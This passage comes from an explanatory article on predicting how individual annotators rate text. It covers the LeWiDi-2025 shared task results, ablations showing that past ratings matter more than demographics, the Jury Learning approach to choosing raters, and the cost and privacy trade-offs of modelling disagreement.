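Even the gain from demographics came mostly from identifying individual raters. The details helped mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and so worked like an ID number. They helped less with raters who shared a combination, such as the 86 White women in their fifties with some college education in the sentiment data. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in the training data, neither demographics nor IDs meaningfully improved on the text alone.

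They also point out that Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite, that demographics helped more than IDs, so the result may depend on the data and the model's design. Still, the result suggests a problem with the Epstein test, in which the same people rated the training and held-out posts. Twenty-five answers on a scale from 0 to 6 will identify almost anyone, so the forests may have partly learned the habits of particular raters.

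The 25 answers have an advantage over demographics because they show how a person reads posts. The researchers could easily check whether that is enough for a new user by training the forests on four-fifths of the raters in the existing data and testing them on the rest.

### What won the 2025 competition?

The Learning with Disagreements competition tested both approaches on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its two tasks. Task A was to predict the spread of answers to an item, and Task B was to predict each rater's answer. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets:

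- **Irony:** 506 raters said whether replies on Reddit and Twitter were ironic, in nine languages.
- **Sarcasm:** 872 raters scored replies from 1 to 6.
- **Paraphrase:** the same four people scored how similar 500 pairs of questions were, from -5 to 5.
- **Inference:** four people judged whether one text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and could choose more than one answer.

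*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. Sorensen and Choi trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, on more than 40 other datasets and then on the competition's own data. To predict a person's answer, they gave the model a prompt with 16 to 35 of that person's past ratings, on average, followed by the new item.

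The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), prompted GPT-4o with ten of each rater's past labels, without training a model. A third team, twinhter, trained a BERT-based model on pairs of a text and a rater.

The table gives their scores, where lower is better. The baseline predicts the most common answer or spread in the training data for every item.

| Data and task | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
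|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, spread | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Irony, each rater | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Sarcasm, spread | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Sarcasm, each rater | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Paraphrase, spread | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Paraphrase, each rater | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference, spread | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |
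| Inference, each rater | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

For individual raters, the score is the share of wrong answers on the irony and inference tasks and, on the other two tasks, the average error as a fraction of the scale. Opt-ICL was therefore off by an average of about 0.8 points on the sarcasm scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On irony, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, only 2.7 percentage points less often than the baseline.

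Some of the error in predicting the spread is unavoidable. For irony, the score adds up the errors in the shares of "ironic" and "not ironic". Suppose that 30% of people would call a reply ironic and a model predicts exactly that. If five randomly chosen people rate the reply, the model's average score will be 0.35 through chance alone. Opt-ICL's score of 0.422 therefore looks better than it does at first.

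However, the teams had the advantage of knowing which people had rated each test item. The three best systems all predicted those people's answers and combined them. For a post that nobody has rated, a platform would have to predict the answers of everyone in its pool of raters, or of a sample of them.

That can be slow. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to predict 18,693 irony ratings, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that speed, predicting how all 506 raters would judge 1,000 new posts would take nearly four weeks. Sorensen and Choi say they had not optimized the system for speed.

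The predicted level of disagreement also depends on how a system combines the predictions for individual raters. If five raters each have a 40% chance of calling a reply ironic, the most likely answer from each is "not ironic". Counting those answers predicts that nobody will find it ironic, while averaging the probabilities predicts that 40% will. Sorensen and Choi averaged probabilities on two datasets. On the other two, they used a mixture of both methods because it had worked better on development data.

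### Past ratings matter most

Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. The table gives the error in predicting individual raters.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 |
| Without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| With only one past rating | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 |
| Without training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 |

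As in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues, a person's past ratings were far more useful than demographics. Training on the competition data helped on irony and sarcasm, which had tens of thousands of ratings, but made no significant difference on paraphrase, which had only 1,600.

The paraphrase result also shows that a prompt can give a model information about a rater that training does not. The system had trained on hundreds of ratings from each of the four people, labeled by rater, but it still did much worse when the prompt contained only one rating from the person it was predicting.

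Models may often learn raters' habits from past ratings. One of the paraphrase raters gave a 0 much more often than the others. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models reproduced this pattern, and never predicted a 0 for two people who rarely used it. The models were worse at detecting that a text could divide people, and often predicted that everyone would agree when an item looked straightforward. In one example, someone recalls the old Indian coins that could pay for a whole day, and another person replies "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, though it looks like an ordinary question.

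None of these results show how well the systems would work for new people, because everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data. The organizers name this as a limitation.

### Choosing a jury

Even if a model predicts everyone's answers well, someone has to decide whose answers count when a platform needs a single decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a moderator makes this choice explicitly by specifying who should sit on a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit those seats from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment. It repeats this with other suitable raters and reports the median of the juries' average ratings.

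The choice of jury can reverse a decision. Suppose that 70% of the people in a targeted group find a comment toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else. On a jury of 12 with seven members from the targeted group, an average of 5.9 jurors would call the comment toxic. With eight, the average would be 6.4, more than half. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its decision, so a moderator can see how sensitive the decision is to the jury's makeup.

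Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and they changed the decision on 14% of comments. Their system, which models individual jurors, predicted each juror's labels with a mean absolute error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. It also predicted the combined labels better (0.27 versus 0.41), so modelling individuals can help even researchers who want only a consensus.

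Giving a group more seats on the jury doesn't add people to the data. If a dataset contains very few non-binary raters, a jury with 31.5 times their usual share will draw on the same few people repeatedly, so their mistakes and personal habits will count for more. Assigning seats by demographic group is also a rough way to include a viewpoint, since beliefs divided raters much more than race did in the study by Sap and colleagues.

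### What does it cost to keep the disagreement?

Training a model on the spread of ratings costs little if several people have already rated each post. The main extra expense is collecting enough ratings for a reliable test. At the Epstein study's rate of roughly 50 cents per rating, going from six to 15 ratings per post on 300 test posts would cost about $1,350 before fees.

To predict individual answers, researchers need to store each person's answers under an ID and collect enough of them to train a model. A platform that personalised its feed this way would have to ask each new user to fill in a questionnaire or rate some posts first. Anyone who declined could still get the consensus model's scores.

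Those answers could reveal a good deal about a person's beliefs. Epstein and colleagues write that their questionnaire does not rely on sensitive personal attributes, and it never asks about religion or politics directly. But some of the posts people respond to celebrate the birth of Christ, discuss support for Palestine or declare loyalty to the MAGA movement.

A platform could reduce this risk by keeping the answers on the user's device. It would score each post once with the consensus model and send the 19 scores with the post. The random forests need much less computing power than a language model, so a phone or laptop could probably make the personal adjustments itself.
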